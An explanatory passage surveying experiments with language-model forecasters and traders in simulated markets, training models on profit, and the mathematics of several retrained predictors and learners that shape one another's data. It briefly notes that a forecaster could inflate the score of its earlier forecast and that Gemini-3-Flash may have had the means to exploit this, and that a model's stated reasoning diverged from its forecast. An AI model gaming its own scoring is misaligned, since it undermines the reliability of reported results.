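Paying forecasters for accuracy does not by itself rule out a bubble. If the price exceeds 60 by an amount that grows 5% per period, and everyone expects this, every forecast comes true and everyone earns the maximum. Economists call this a rational bubble, and it can last until forecasters reach the cap. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether prices grew faster than they would in a rational bubble. Prices did so in 19 of Qwen3-14B's 20 bubbles and four of the five human ones, but in only one of o3's six.

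That is weak evidence that o3's bubbles were rational. Its prices climbed to an average peak of 810 in about eight periods, but growth of 5% per period would enlarge a gap by only half in that time, so the price must have jumped at some point. The test also had few observations.

### Adding the last price change once or twice

Saxena and colleagues conclude that a model produces a bubble only if it has middling ability in mathematics and science and extrapolates boldly. To measure boldness, they gave every model the same invented price history and asked it to predict the price in period 8. The last two known prices were 63.49 in period 5 and 67.47 in period 6, a rise of 3.98.

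A forecaster who adds this rise once forecasts 71.45. If all six do so, the price in period 7 is 70.9, a rise of only 3.4, and the trend starts to fade. A forecaster who remembers that period 8 is two periods away adds the rise twice and forecasts 75.43. If all six do that, the price in period 7 is 74.7, a rise of 7.2, which is nearly double the previous one. A weaker model might therefore keep the market calm by mistakenly adding the rise only once. A strong model can avoid strengthening the trend by dividing 3 by 0.05 and forecasting 60.

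Qwen3-14B allows a cleaner test because users can switch off the reasoning it writes before answering. It produced bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but asked the model to consider quadratic and exponential trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. They acknowledge that this request may have changed more than the type of extrapolation. But the pay rule was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the differences in how often bubbles formed.

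### Identical line-ups with different endings

Markets of identical copies were mostly predictable, with only Qwen3-32B producing bubbles in some runs and not in others. Saxena and colleagues also built a market from six different models: two that always produced bubbles in markets of their own copies (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that were stable but biased (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that forecast the fundamental price (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini). They ran this mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

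About half the runs contained a bubble. The large price swings came in the first 25 periods in 30% of runs, came in the last 25 after a quiet first half in 12%, and lasted throughout in 10%. In another 30% of runs the price stayed calm and close to 60, and in 18% it fluctuated without a bubble. The variety remained when the researchers lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so random sampling was not its only cause.

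Two bubble-prone models out of six could not have driven the price this high alone. The price passed about 655, which would have been impossible if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60. A separate test of how these two adapt placed each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, lost points as the price rose, and switched to following the trend.

| Sixth forecaster | Periods to peak | Periods from peak to half | Its points per period | Points per copy of Qwen3-14B |
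|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | not given | not given |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |

Following the trend made sense for each forecaster, since a forecast of 60 earns nothing once the price passes 67. Gemini-3-Flash outscored its neighbours and made the bubbles sharper. In its written reasoning, it predicted the other forecasters' answers before choosing its own. GPT-5 Mini moved more cautiously, combining the fundamental price with the trend before dropping the fundamental price. It slowed the bubbles but earned less than the copies of Qwen3-14B around it. So when stronger models adapt, they do not always make a market more volatile or outscore the other forecasters.

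A forecaster in this market can also influence the score of its previous forecast, because that forecast is scored against the current price, which its forecast of the next price helps set. Raising one forecast by 10 raises the current price by about 1.6. The price formula sometimes appeared in Gemini-3-Flash's output even though it was not in the prompt, so the model may have had the information needed to exploit this. But its higher earnings could have come simply from predicting the other forecasters well.

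### Reversing the feedback

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) ran the two markets of Heemeijer and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60. Six copies of a model forecast the price one period ahead for 50 periods, and the prompt described the kind of market they were in.

Under negative feedback, GPT-4 settled in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 in about 25, compared with fewer than 10 for most human groups. GPT-3.5's swings sometimes grew before they shrank. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 drifted far from 60 in long waves and did not settle.

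The researchers also estimated how much of the last price change each forecaster added to its forecast. People added an average of 0.67 of the change under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same contrast. Under positive feedback, GPT-4's figures were close to the human ones and GPT-3.5's were higher. The models' forecasting rules varied less than people's did.

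Memory affected the results more than temperature did. Every prompt contained the full history of prices and of the model's own forecasts, and the memory setting determined how many of its earlier written answers were added. GPT-4 settled in both markets when it saw three or five earlier answers, but in neither when it saw only one. Saxena and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they varied memory between zero, two and four answers. Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in 56 of 58 runs across their settings. They used newer models and a different market, and either change could explain the difference in sensitivity.

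A language model's written explanation can differ from its forecast, as happened in one of GPT-3.5's bubbles. The price stopped rising when one copy forecast 2.5 less than it had the period before, although it wrote that the price would rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to randomness in the model's sampling. After the price paused, other copies began to forecast a decline, and the price started to fall.

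### Models that trade for profit

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) told models to maximise their trading earnings. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14, which was its fundamental value throughout. Each period, the market collected all orders and set the price at which the most shares would trade.

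They ran markets with 20 copies of one model and compared them with 19 human markets run under similar instructions. The typical distances from 14 given below are the square roots of the mean squared distances they report. The human figure is for the average price path of all the human markets.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Price path |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
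| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubbles and crashes |

They also ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a smaller bubble than is typical in human markets. The models' average final wealth ranged only from 669 to 690. A trader who never bought or sold would have ended with about 674 on average, from interest, dividends and the final buyback. Because one trader's gain from trading was another's loss, the narrow range means that no model gained much at the others' expense.

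The models earned cash from forecasting as well as trading. Each period they forecast the price at four horizons, and every forecast within 2.5 of the actual price added 5 units to their cash at the end. Up to 103 forecasts could be scored before the market closed, so accurate forecasting could add about 515 units, roughly three quarters of what a passive trader ended with. The models therefore resemble the people in earlier experiments who both forecast and traded.

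The models' prompt also gave the buyback price of 14 several times and included a warning against paying more near the end, which made their task easier. This may explain why these markets were calmer than those where a model had to work out the fundamental price itself. It doesn't explain the gap between models and people, because the human instructions were similar.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* also finds, in a 2026 simulation, that a share's price followed its underlying value more closely as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. However, random traders are an easy standard to beat.

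A double auction tests whether traders who know only their own valuations can find the right price by bargaining. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) bases its auction on a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers each wanted one unit per round, and eleven sellers each had one to sell. Buyers' maximum prices ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps, as did sellers' minimum prices. Supply meets demand at $2.00, with six units traded.

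In each of five rounds, the program picked traders at random, one at a time, either to improve the best bid or offer or to accept one. Each round lasted at most 300 turns. The prompt told each trader to maximise profit and gave it the record of past offers and trades. The researchers ran each model ten times. In the table, price spread is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, and the last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realised.

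| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price spread, rounds 1 and 5 | Gains realised, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | not given |

None of the models converged as well as Smith's participants, although the human figures come from a single session. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, ahead of the larger GPT-5.4. The larger model's traders mostly improved on the standing offer one cent at a time and seldom accepted a price until the gap between bid and offer had almost closed. Closing a gap of one dollar this way takes 100 of the 300 turns, so rounds often ended before profitable trades could happen. In round 4, the traders realised only 36% of the $7.50 in available gains.

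GPT-5.4 mini's sellers behaved similarly, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements exceeded 25 cents. Such jumps closed deals sooner and are consistent with its average price of more than $2.00. Struski and colleagues note that a higher turn limit might have allowed more trades. They also caution that the result doesn't show smaller models are generally better, because they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

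### What the comparisons allow

Each study can show how its models differ from one another under the same rules and, more roughly, from people. Comparing forecasters in one study with traders in another is much harder.

| Study | Stated goal | How the price forms | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Accuracy | Formula, with forecasts of the following price | 6 | 50 periods |
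| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Accuracy | Formula, with forecasts of the same price | 6 | 50 periods |
| Henning and colleagues | Trading earnings, plus pay for accuracy | One auction per period | 20 or 24 | 30 periods |
| Struski and colleagues | Trading profit | Individual bids and offers | 22 | 5 rounds |

The largest bubbles appeared among models whose goal was accuracy, whereas Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz found larger swings among human traders than among human forecasters. The models' markets differed in more than the goal, so these results don't show that models respond to the two incentives in the opposite way to people. The forecasting market with the large bubbles used the two-period rule, which strengthens trends, and let the price jump by hundreds in one period. The models that traded shares could only place orders within 20% of the last price and knew their shares would be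 worth 14 at the end. None of these studies changed the goal from accuracy to profit while keeping the market and the model the same.

GPT-3.5 forecasters produced long upward drifts under positive feedback, and GPT-3.5 share traders produced a price that kept rising. Both results are consistent with a general tendency to extend trends whatever the stated goal, although two different markets are weak evidence for it.

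The studies also disagree about whether stronger models make better markets. Skill at calculation helps much more in the forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues than in the double auction. In the forecasting market, a model could work out the fundamental price from the dividend and the interest rate, and that price was the obvious forecast. In the double auction, no trader had enough information to calculate $2.00, and a good outcome required traders to give up a little profit before time ran out.

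### A payoff that exists only in the prompt

When engineers train a model on a reward, the size of the reward helps determine how the weights change. Under simple gradient training with a fixed learning rate, multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the updates ten times larger. A payoff in a prompt is only part of the text that the model reads, so multiplying it by ten would change only some digits, and the effect would depend on what earlier training taught the model to do with such text.

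In the double auction, a trader that holds out for the last cent and misses a deal earns nothing that round. Training on profit would reward the model for accepting sooner, provided it sometimes tried doing so. The prompted GPT-5.4 traders, by contrast, had only a record of their failures to read. Their average number of trades in the five rounds was 2.6, 3.8, 3.0, 2.2 and 3.5, with no steady improvement.

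Models can still learn from a prompt, as Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini did when they stopped forecasting 60 and followed the trend. But this learning lasts only while the text is in the prompt. The weights don't change, so the same model starts the next run by forecasting 60 again.

A pretrained model may also have read about the experiment. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked it to identify their source. The models o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the 2008 paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash described its main result. These five include all three models that stayed near 60. Saxena and colleagues argue that memory did not drive the results, since no model knew how high the human bubbles went and none reproduced the human prices. The behaviour of o3 supports this argument, because it recognised the experiment and still produced bubbles. Even so,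 a forecast of 60 from a model that knows the paper can't show what a model without that knowledge would learn from being rewarded for accuracy.

### Training the weights on profit

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained the weights of small language models on profit in a trading market, alongside a separate pricing game. In the trading market, two traders privately learn the value of an asset each period and place orders. Other traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets a price proportional to it, so a larger order earns more per unit of mispricing but moves the price against the trader.

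Training used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program runs eight sessions with the same random draws, compares what each answer earned with the group's average, and makes the answers that earned more than average more likely. Both traders were copies of the model in training. In the main version, each order also received credit for profits in later periods, so a model could in principle learn that greedy orders provoke a rival.

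The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly the value that its prompt displayed. Whether this looks like cooperation or fierce competition depends on how much random trading there is:

| Amount of random trading | Order per unit of value at the Nash equilibrium | Order that maximises joint profit | Order the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

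In the second market, the two copies earned about 15% more than at the Nash equilibrium, as if they had agreed to trade less. But the model's orders did not depend on its rival's actions, and it ordered the same amount when it traded alone. It learned the same behavior when the researchers rewarded it only for the current period's profit, which removes any incentive to avoid retaliation.

The pair had not reached an equilibrium either. A trader could have gained about 24% of a normal period's earnings by ordering more for one period. Training stopped improving the model once all eight sessions produced identical orders, because every answer then earned exactly the group's average and there was nothing to reinforce. The model's final behavior therefore depended on its early behavior and narrow experimentation as well as on the reward.

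This result does not hold for every model. Qwen3-1.7B barely traded before training and ended near the Nash equilibrium. GPT-5.5, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, also placed orders close to the Nash level on average, while another model did not reach that level even after training on profit. When Tran and Yu replaced the copy with a scripted rival that punished large orders, models trained with credit for later profits did learn to avoid punishment.

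In *Learning to Sell* (2026), reinforcement learning made a seller better at winning surplus from buyers, including on assets the seller had not seen in training. The buyers' weights stayed fixed, so the buyers did not learn in response to the seller.

No comparable study appears to have trained language models on forecast error in a market that their forecasts move. Turtel and colleagues trained models on forecasting scores, but for events that the forecasts could not influence. A matching market experiment would start two groups from the same model and train one on forecast error and the other on trading profit. Both groups would face the same price law, and a computer would turn their forecasts into trades. The group trained on forecast error would need a stop-gradient update, because GRPO would also reward forecasts that moved the price towards themselves.

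## Several models retrained on data they jointly shape

Several navigation services usually forecast delays on the same roads, and drivers choose their routes using these forecasts. Each service therefore retrains on delays that its rivals' forecasts helped cause. Its model can go out of date even if its engineers change nothing, because drivers may take different routes after a rival updates its model.

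Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory of repeated retraining to several models that jointly shape their data. Each agent's distribution map depends on the models that all the agents deploy. The map can be the same for every agent, as with services that forecast traffic on the same roads. It can also differ between agents, as with universities that screen applicants, since each attracts different students, who may tailor their applications to several universities. An agent's prediction error depends only on its own model and data, so its engineers can retrain the model without knowing anything about the others.

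### Stable points and Nash equilibria

With several agents, a performatively stable point is a set of models that each best fit the data the whole set produces. At a Nash equilibrium, each agent also accounts for how its own model changes its data.

Narang and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the agents' reactions are weak enough in total. For each agent i, take the ratio from the single-learner theorem, rᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where εᵢ now measures how far agent i's data shift when any of the models change. There is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it, if

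√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

With a ratio of 0.5, three agents get a value of 0.87 and pass this test, but four get exactly 1 and fail. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the test reduces to the single-learner condition when there is only one agent.

The guarantee for Nash equilibria requires stricter conditions. The same square root must be below ½, and the agents' incentives to alter their data must not drive their models apart. Narang and colleagues show that rival election forecasters whose forecasts affect turnout meet the second condition if each forecaster's effect on its own data is large compared with its rivals' effects.

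Learning also takes longer, because an agent has to find out how its model affects its data. An agent that observes only its own loss may need a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of parameters in the models. If the data respond linearly, an agent can deploy slightly randomised versions of its model and observe how the data change. The number of rounds then grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

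### What ignoring one's influence costs

When agents minimise error in the straight-line world, the stable point and the Nash equilibrium coincide, because every agent's error is zero at f*. Narang and colleagues therefore compared the two under a different loss, in a simulation of price competition between Uber and Lyft at eleven locations in Boston. The simulation used real ride data and assumed that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%. Each platform's loss was the negative of its revenue from changing prices, plus a penalty for large changes. Together, the platforms achieved 89.9% of the best possible joint result at the Nash equilibrium, compared with 82.9% at the stable point.

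These agents learn from revenue, so the simulation compares two ways of training on outcomes, with and without a stop-gradient. It does not test whether prediction error or revenue is the better training signal.

A version with one location shows where the loss comes from. Suppose that when a platform raises its price by x and its rival raises its price by x′, the platform's demand is 12 − x + cx′, where c is the number of customers who switch to it for each unit of the rival's increase. Each platform's payoff is half the product of x and its demand, minus a penalty of x²/2. A platform trained with a stop-gradient treats demand as fixed, so only the penalty limits its price.

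| Switching, c | Solution | Price rise | Payoff per platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stable point | 4.80 | 11.52 |
| 0.5 | Nash equilibrium | 3.43 | 11.76 |
| 0.5 | Best for both | 4.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.9 | Stable point | 5.71 | 16.33 |
| 0.9 | Nash equilibrium | 3.87 | 14.98 |
| 0.9 | Best for both | 5.45 | 16.36 |

The platforms charge too much at the stable point because they ignore the customers they lose, and too little at the Nash equilibrium because neither counts the customers that its own high price would send to the other. If many customers switch between platforms, the platforms earn more by ignoring their influence on demand than by accounting for it, but they earn less if few customers switch. The Boston result therefore depends on the assumed demand, and Narang and colleagues leave open how the two solutions compare in general.

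In another setup, one platform accounted for all reactions while the other set prices as if demand had stayed at its original level. The better-informed platform earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium, probably because its rival's high prices led customers to switch to it.

### Who influences whom

Narang and colleagues' test adds up the strength of all the influences but doesn't account for which agent influences which. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, put the influences in a matrix, Γ. The entry in row i and column j is the furthest that agent i's best fit can move when agent j's model moves by one unit. They calculate it by dividing the largest effect of agent j's model on the slope of agent i's loss by the smallest curvature of that loss.

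If agent j's model is dⱼ away from the stable point, then after one round of retraining agent i's model is at most

Γᵢ₁d₁ + Γᵢ₂d₂ + … + Γᵢₖdₖ

away from it. Every further round applies the matrix again. Its spectral radius is the factor by which repeated multiplication makes deviations grow or shrink per round in the long run. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that if the spectral radius is below 1, there is a single stable point and retraining converges to it from any start.

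Imagine three navigation services, A, B and C, that each forecast the delay on a different road. When B's forecast rises by a minute, drivers move to A's road and add 0.7 minutes to the delay there. C's forecast affects B's road in the same way, and A's forecast affects C's road. The matrix is

| | A's forecast | B's forecast | C's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay on A's road | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Delay on B's road | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
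| Delay on C's road | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

If A's forecast is off by one minute, C's next forecast is off by 0.7 minutes, B's is then off by 0.49, and A's is off by 0.343 after three rounds. Each round multiplies the deviation by 0.7, the spectral radius, so retraining converges. The older test gives √(3 × 0.7²) = 1.21, so it can't certify that this group converges. As the ring gets longer, the older test's figure rises while the spectral radius stays at 0.7.

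The advantage disappears when every agent influences every other agent. Suppose each of k agents moves every other agent's best fit by 0.1. If all of them are off by one unit, each is off by 0.1 × (k − 1) in the next round, so the spectral radius is 0.1 × (k − 1). This is 0.9 for ten agents and exactly 1 for eleven, so the guarantee holds for at most ten agents. The older test has the same limit, giving 0.95 for ten agents and 1.05 for eleven.

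As agents are added, convergence slows well before it stops being guaranteed. A system of six of these agents has a spectral radius of 0.5 and needs 10 rounds to shrink a deviation to a thousandth of its size, while a system of ten needs 66. Mahrous and Di Pietro found a similar slowdown in simulations of 100 agents with random links.

### Whether more predictors mean less stability

In this example, every new agent adds 0.1 to the feedback. In the straight-line world with N agents, the outcome depends on the average forecast, so each agent's influence is b/N and the spectral radius is the absolute value of b for any N. A larger group is therefore less stable only if newcomers add influence without reducing anyone else's. A new investment fund that brings new capital to a market would add influence in this way, while a new forecaster that only takes readers from existing ones would leave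 the total unchanged.

Even when the spectral radius is below 1, an agent's deviation can grow before it shrinks. Suppose each of two agents keeps half of its own deviation every round, and the first also adds five times the second's deviation from the previous round. The spectral radius is 0.5. If the first agent starts with no deviation and the second starts with a deviation of 1, the first agent's deviation is 5 after one round, 5 again after two, and then 3.75 and 2.5. It eventually shrinks by about half per round, but a company that watched only the first few rounds would think its model was failing.

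Finite data add a further error. If sampling noise moves each refit by at most a fixed amount, the models end up within a band around the stable point instead of at it. The band's width is proportional to 1/(1 − s), where s is a shrinking factor that can be set just above the spectral radius, so the same noise produces a wider band as the spectral radius approaches 1.

Engineers can lower the entries of Γ by penalising each model for moving away from a fixed reference model. When the loss is half the squared error, its curvature is 1. Adding half the squared distance from the reference doubles the curvature and halves every entry. For agents that move each other by 0.1, the guarantee would then extend from ten agents to twenty, but the group would settle at a different point, somewhere between the old stable point and the reference models.

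Measuring Γ for real companies would be hard because each entry describes how one company's best fit would change if another company deployed a different model. Records of past deployments can be misleading, since a snowstorm changes every service's forecasts and every road's delays at the same time. Making small, deliberate changes to one model, as Narang and colleagues do to estimate influence, would give better evidence.

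### Above the threshold

A spectral radius above 1 removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that retraining will fail. One reason is that Γ records the size of each influence but not its sign. Suppose two agents forecast two quantities:

y₁ = a₁ + 0.8 × (f₁ + f₂)

y₂ = a₂ − 0.8 × (f₁ + f₂)

All four entries of Γ are 0.8, so its spectral radius is 1.6, but retraining still reaches the stable point from any start within two rounds. For example, if the first forecast is initially off by 1 and the second is correct, the deviations are 0.8 and −0.8 after one round and cancel to zero after the next.

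As with a single forecaster, smaller steps can make a diverging group converge when the feedback is negative but not when it is positive. Suppose there are twenty-one agents, and each unit increase in one agent's forecast lowers every other agent's outcome by 0.1. The spectral radius is 2, so full retraining does not converge. The agents will converge if each moves its forecast less than two thirds of the way to its latest outcome, by the step-size rule α < 2/(1 − b) with b = −2.

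Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that every learner fails for a while in certain constructed cases. In these cases, the agents have complete information about their world except for whether a hidden signal is positive or negative. The spectral radius is 1 + e, where e is small, and the two possible signs lead to stable points that are far apart. Because of noise, no learning method can reliably identify the sign for about 1/(2e) rounds, which is 50 rounds when the spectral radius is 1.01. During that time, the group's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Sharing information wouldn't help, since the proof also covers a single learner with all the agents' data.

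The result is weaker than the "phase transition" in the paper's title suggests. It covers one family of worlds for a limited time, and Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that other systems with a spectral radius above 1 may be learnable. The result also depends heavily on noise. If the spectral radius is 1 − e, the two stable points are just as far apart, a learner on the wrong side does just as badly, and the same proof applies. Their convergence theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that every agent refits without sampling error.

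### Many predictors of one outcome

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied a group of predictors whose spectral radius can be far above 1. Their example is a market in which several hedge funds predict the same price and move it by trading. Each predictor i has a positive influence λᵢ, which could represent a fund's capital. Higher forecasts lower the outcome, so the feedback is negative. The sum of the influences is the collective influence, L.

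In a simplified version where each predictor submits one number, the outcome is

y = a − (λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λₙfₙ)

Each predictor tries to reduce its own squared error, and none considers the group. Yet there is a single function that falls whenever a predictor takes a small step to reduce its error. Mathematicians call it a potential function. If S is the weighted sum in brackets, the function is

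Φ = ½S² + ½(λ₁f₁² + … + λₙfₙ²) − aS

The slope of Φ with respect to fᵢ is λᵢ(fᵢ − y). This is λᵢ times the derivative that a stop-gradient update follows when the loss is half the squared error, so the two point in the same direction. Φ is shaped like a bowl with the stable point at the bottom. Predictors that take small enough steps therefore move downhill together and can't cycle.

With positive feedback, a similar function exists, but it is bowl-shaped only while the collective influence is below 1. Above 1, it curves downward in at least one direction, and small steps lead away from the stable point.

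Piliouras and Yu studied models that put weights on several features, where each model's weights must be positive and sum to 1. They proved that if the learning rates are small enough given the predictors' influence on the outcome, the predictors converge to the stable point from any start where all weights are positive, even if their learning rates differ somewhat. They also proved that no other set of models has a lower total loss than the set at this stable point. This holds because all the predictors use the same features and squared error to predict one outcome, which responds linearly to their models. In other settings, such as Narang and colleagues' platforms, stable points can be worse than the alternatives.

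The models learn by a method called exponentiated gradient. Each round, it multiplies every weight by an exponential factor that is larger when raising that weight would reduce the error, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. These are prediction-trained agents, because the method minimises squared prediction error and treats the latest outcomes as fixed, although Piliouras and Yu call it reinforcement learning.

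### From settling to chaos

Piliouras and Yu also proved that for any fixed learning rate shared by all the predictors, however small, the system becomes chaotic if their collective influence is large enough. Their proof covers models with two features, under a condition on how the features vary together. Chaos here means that infinitely many starting points lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate again. The theorem doesn't establish how common these starting points are.

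Their simulation shows what happens from an ordinary start. The two features vary independently, with variances of 3 and 7. Let p be the weight on the first feature, so the second has weight 1 − p. The stable point is p = 0.7. If all the predictors start together and share a learning rate η, the next weight is

p(next) = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20η(1 + L)

Near the stable point, each round multiplies the deviation by approximately

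1 − 4.2η(1 + L)

The same step-size rule applies here, with slope b = −L and learning rate α = 4.2η in the factor 1 − α(1 − b). The weight settles if η is below about 0.476/(1 + L), a limit that shrinks as the collective influence L grows.

| Collective influence, L | Learning rate, η | Multiplier near 0.7 | What the weight does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.05 | −1.1 | Ends up alternating between about 0.57 and 0.83 |
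| 14 | 0.05 | −2.15 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, … |
| 14 | 0.01 | 0.37 | Settles at 0.7 |

The third row is the chaotic case that Piliouras and Yu simulated, and the others follow from the same formula. In the straight-line world, a forecast that overshoots by more each round diverges. A weight has to stay between 0 and 1, so it keeps moving irregularly within that range instead. This irregular movement persisted when the predictors estimated their gradients from small samples of data.

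If every predictor has an influence of 1 and η is 0.05, eight predictors settle but nine do not, even if they start from different models. All nine see the same data, so their updates differ only because their weights differ, and the differences in weights shrink every round. Their weights converge, and the group then behaves like one predictor with an influence of 9.

As with the agents that move each other by 0.1, this depends on newcomers adding to the total influence. If n predictors shared a fixed influence, L and the safe learning rate would not change as n grew. A group whose influence grows can stay stable if its members lower their learning rates, but perhaps none of them knows how large the total has become.

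The simulated world is also odd because no model can forecast accurately in it. The outcome is −L times the average forecast plus noise, so the only accurate forecast is zero, which no model can make because its weights must be positive and sum to 1. At L = 14, the mean squared error is about 470 even at the stable point, and noise contributes only 1 of that. The simulation shows how instability arises, but it is poor evidence about how accurate competing forecasters would be in a real market. Chaos can also arise when agents trained on reward play repeated games.

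### Stability averaged over time

Farina and Perdomo prove a guarantee that holds for any number of agents, however strongly they influence the data. They show that an even mixture of all the models a single no-regret learner has deployed is stable, and they extend this result to groups. If every agent has no regret, an even mixture of all the sets of models the group has deployed is stable, meaning that no agent could have lowered its average loss by using one fixed model throughout if the data had stayed as they were. They prove this for each agent separately, so an agent with no regret has this assurance even if the others learn badly.

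The guarantee requires a suitable learning method. Retraining on only the latest data doesn't qualify, but refitting to all the data collected so far does, provided the loss is sufficiently curved and its slope is bounded. With squared error and a single number to forecast, the refitted model is the average of all past outcomes. For the bridge with y = 80 − 3f, the two methods give very different forecasts:

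| Data used for refitting | Forecasts over five rounds |
|---|---|
| Latest outcome only | 21, 17, 29, −7, 101 |
| All outcomes so far | 21, 17, 23, 19, 20 |

Averaging all past outcomes is the same as using a learning rate of 1 in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. For any negative slope b, this rate eventually falls below 2/(1 − b), so the forecast settles without the service needing to know b in advance. If several services forecast the same delay and each averaged its full history, their forecasts would also settle.

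For losses of this kind, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the remaining instability shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T, where T is the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the bound is about a seventh of its value after 100.

This theorem doesn't cover the chaotic predictors of Piliouras and Yu because their learning rate never shrinks. Their weights still average 0.7 in the long run, since the update can keep every weight strictly between 0 and 1 only if the deviations above and below 0.7 cancel. But a model that stayed at 0.7 would have had a lower loss on the same data, so the predictors have regret and the mixture of their models isn't stable.

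Even when the theorem applies, its guarantee covers only combinations of models that the companies used on the same day. If each company drew a model at random from its own history, the guarantee wouldn't cover the new combinations, which might produce data that none of the companies had seen.

Stability doesn't imply accuracy either. Suppose forecasts must lie between 0 and 100, and the outcome follows y = −10 + 1.5f. A forecaster that starts at 21 and averages all past outcomes drifts slowly upward from the equilibrium of 20 and reaches 100 after about 5,000 rounds. The outcome is then 140, so the forecast is 40 too low every round. The forecaster still has almost no regret, because 100 is the closest forecast it can make to the outcomes it sees. If it had forecast 20 from the start, it would have been exactly right. Regret doesn't reflect this, because it compares models on data that the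 forecaster's own upward drift produced.

Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with even worse examples, in which the stable solution has the highest loss of any solution when each model's effect on the data is taken into account. They leave open the question of which kinds of worlds make stable solutions also optimal.

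## Reward learners in repeated games: settling, cycling and chaos

Game theorists study groups of reward learners that play the same game together repeatedly and shift toward the actions that earned more. Some groups settle at an equilibrium, some circle it, and some behave chaotically. In matching pennies, two reward learners can fail to reach the equilibrium even when they start very close to it.

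### Matching pennies

Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins a point from Ben if the sides match and loses one to him if they differ. A player who favours one side gives the other an advantage, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

Let x be Anna's probability of showing heads minus ½, and let y be the same for Ben. Anna's average payoff is then 4xy and Ben's is −4xy. Suppose both players follow the gradient of their own payoff with learning rate η:

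x(next) = x + 4ηy

y(next) = y − 4ηx

If Ben shows heads too often, Anna moves toward heads, Ben then moves toward tails, and Anna follows. The pair circles the equilibrium, and each step multiplies their squared distance from it, x² + y², by 1 + (4η)². With η = 0.025, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. A lap takes 63 steps and ends 37% further out. Without bounds, the distance would be about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. But probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so players who start one percentage point from equilibrium hit a boundary after roughly 800 steps.

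A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but can't reverse it. At a tenth of the rate, a lap takes ten times as many steps and still ends 3% further out than it began. Anna's gradient includes the full effect of her choice on the current payoff and leaves out only how Ben will react later, so the spiral isn't caused by a stop-gradient either.

Other update rules have the same problem. Multiplicative weights, a standard method, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that is larger for actions that earned a higher reward. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) cites earlier proofs that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this method moves steadily away from any equilibrium in which the players use all their actions. The paper's own results concern chaos in such games.

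### What a curved payoff changes

Now charge Anna a penalty of ½μx² for departing from even odds, and charge Ben ½μy². The number μ is the penalty's curvature. If k is the strength of the interaction, which is 4 in matching pennies, the updates become

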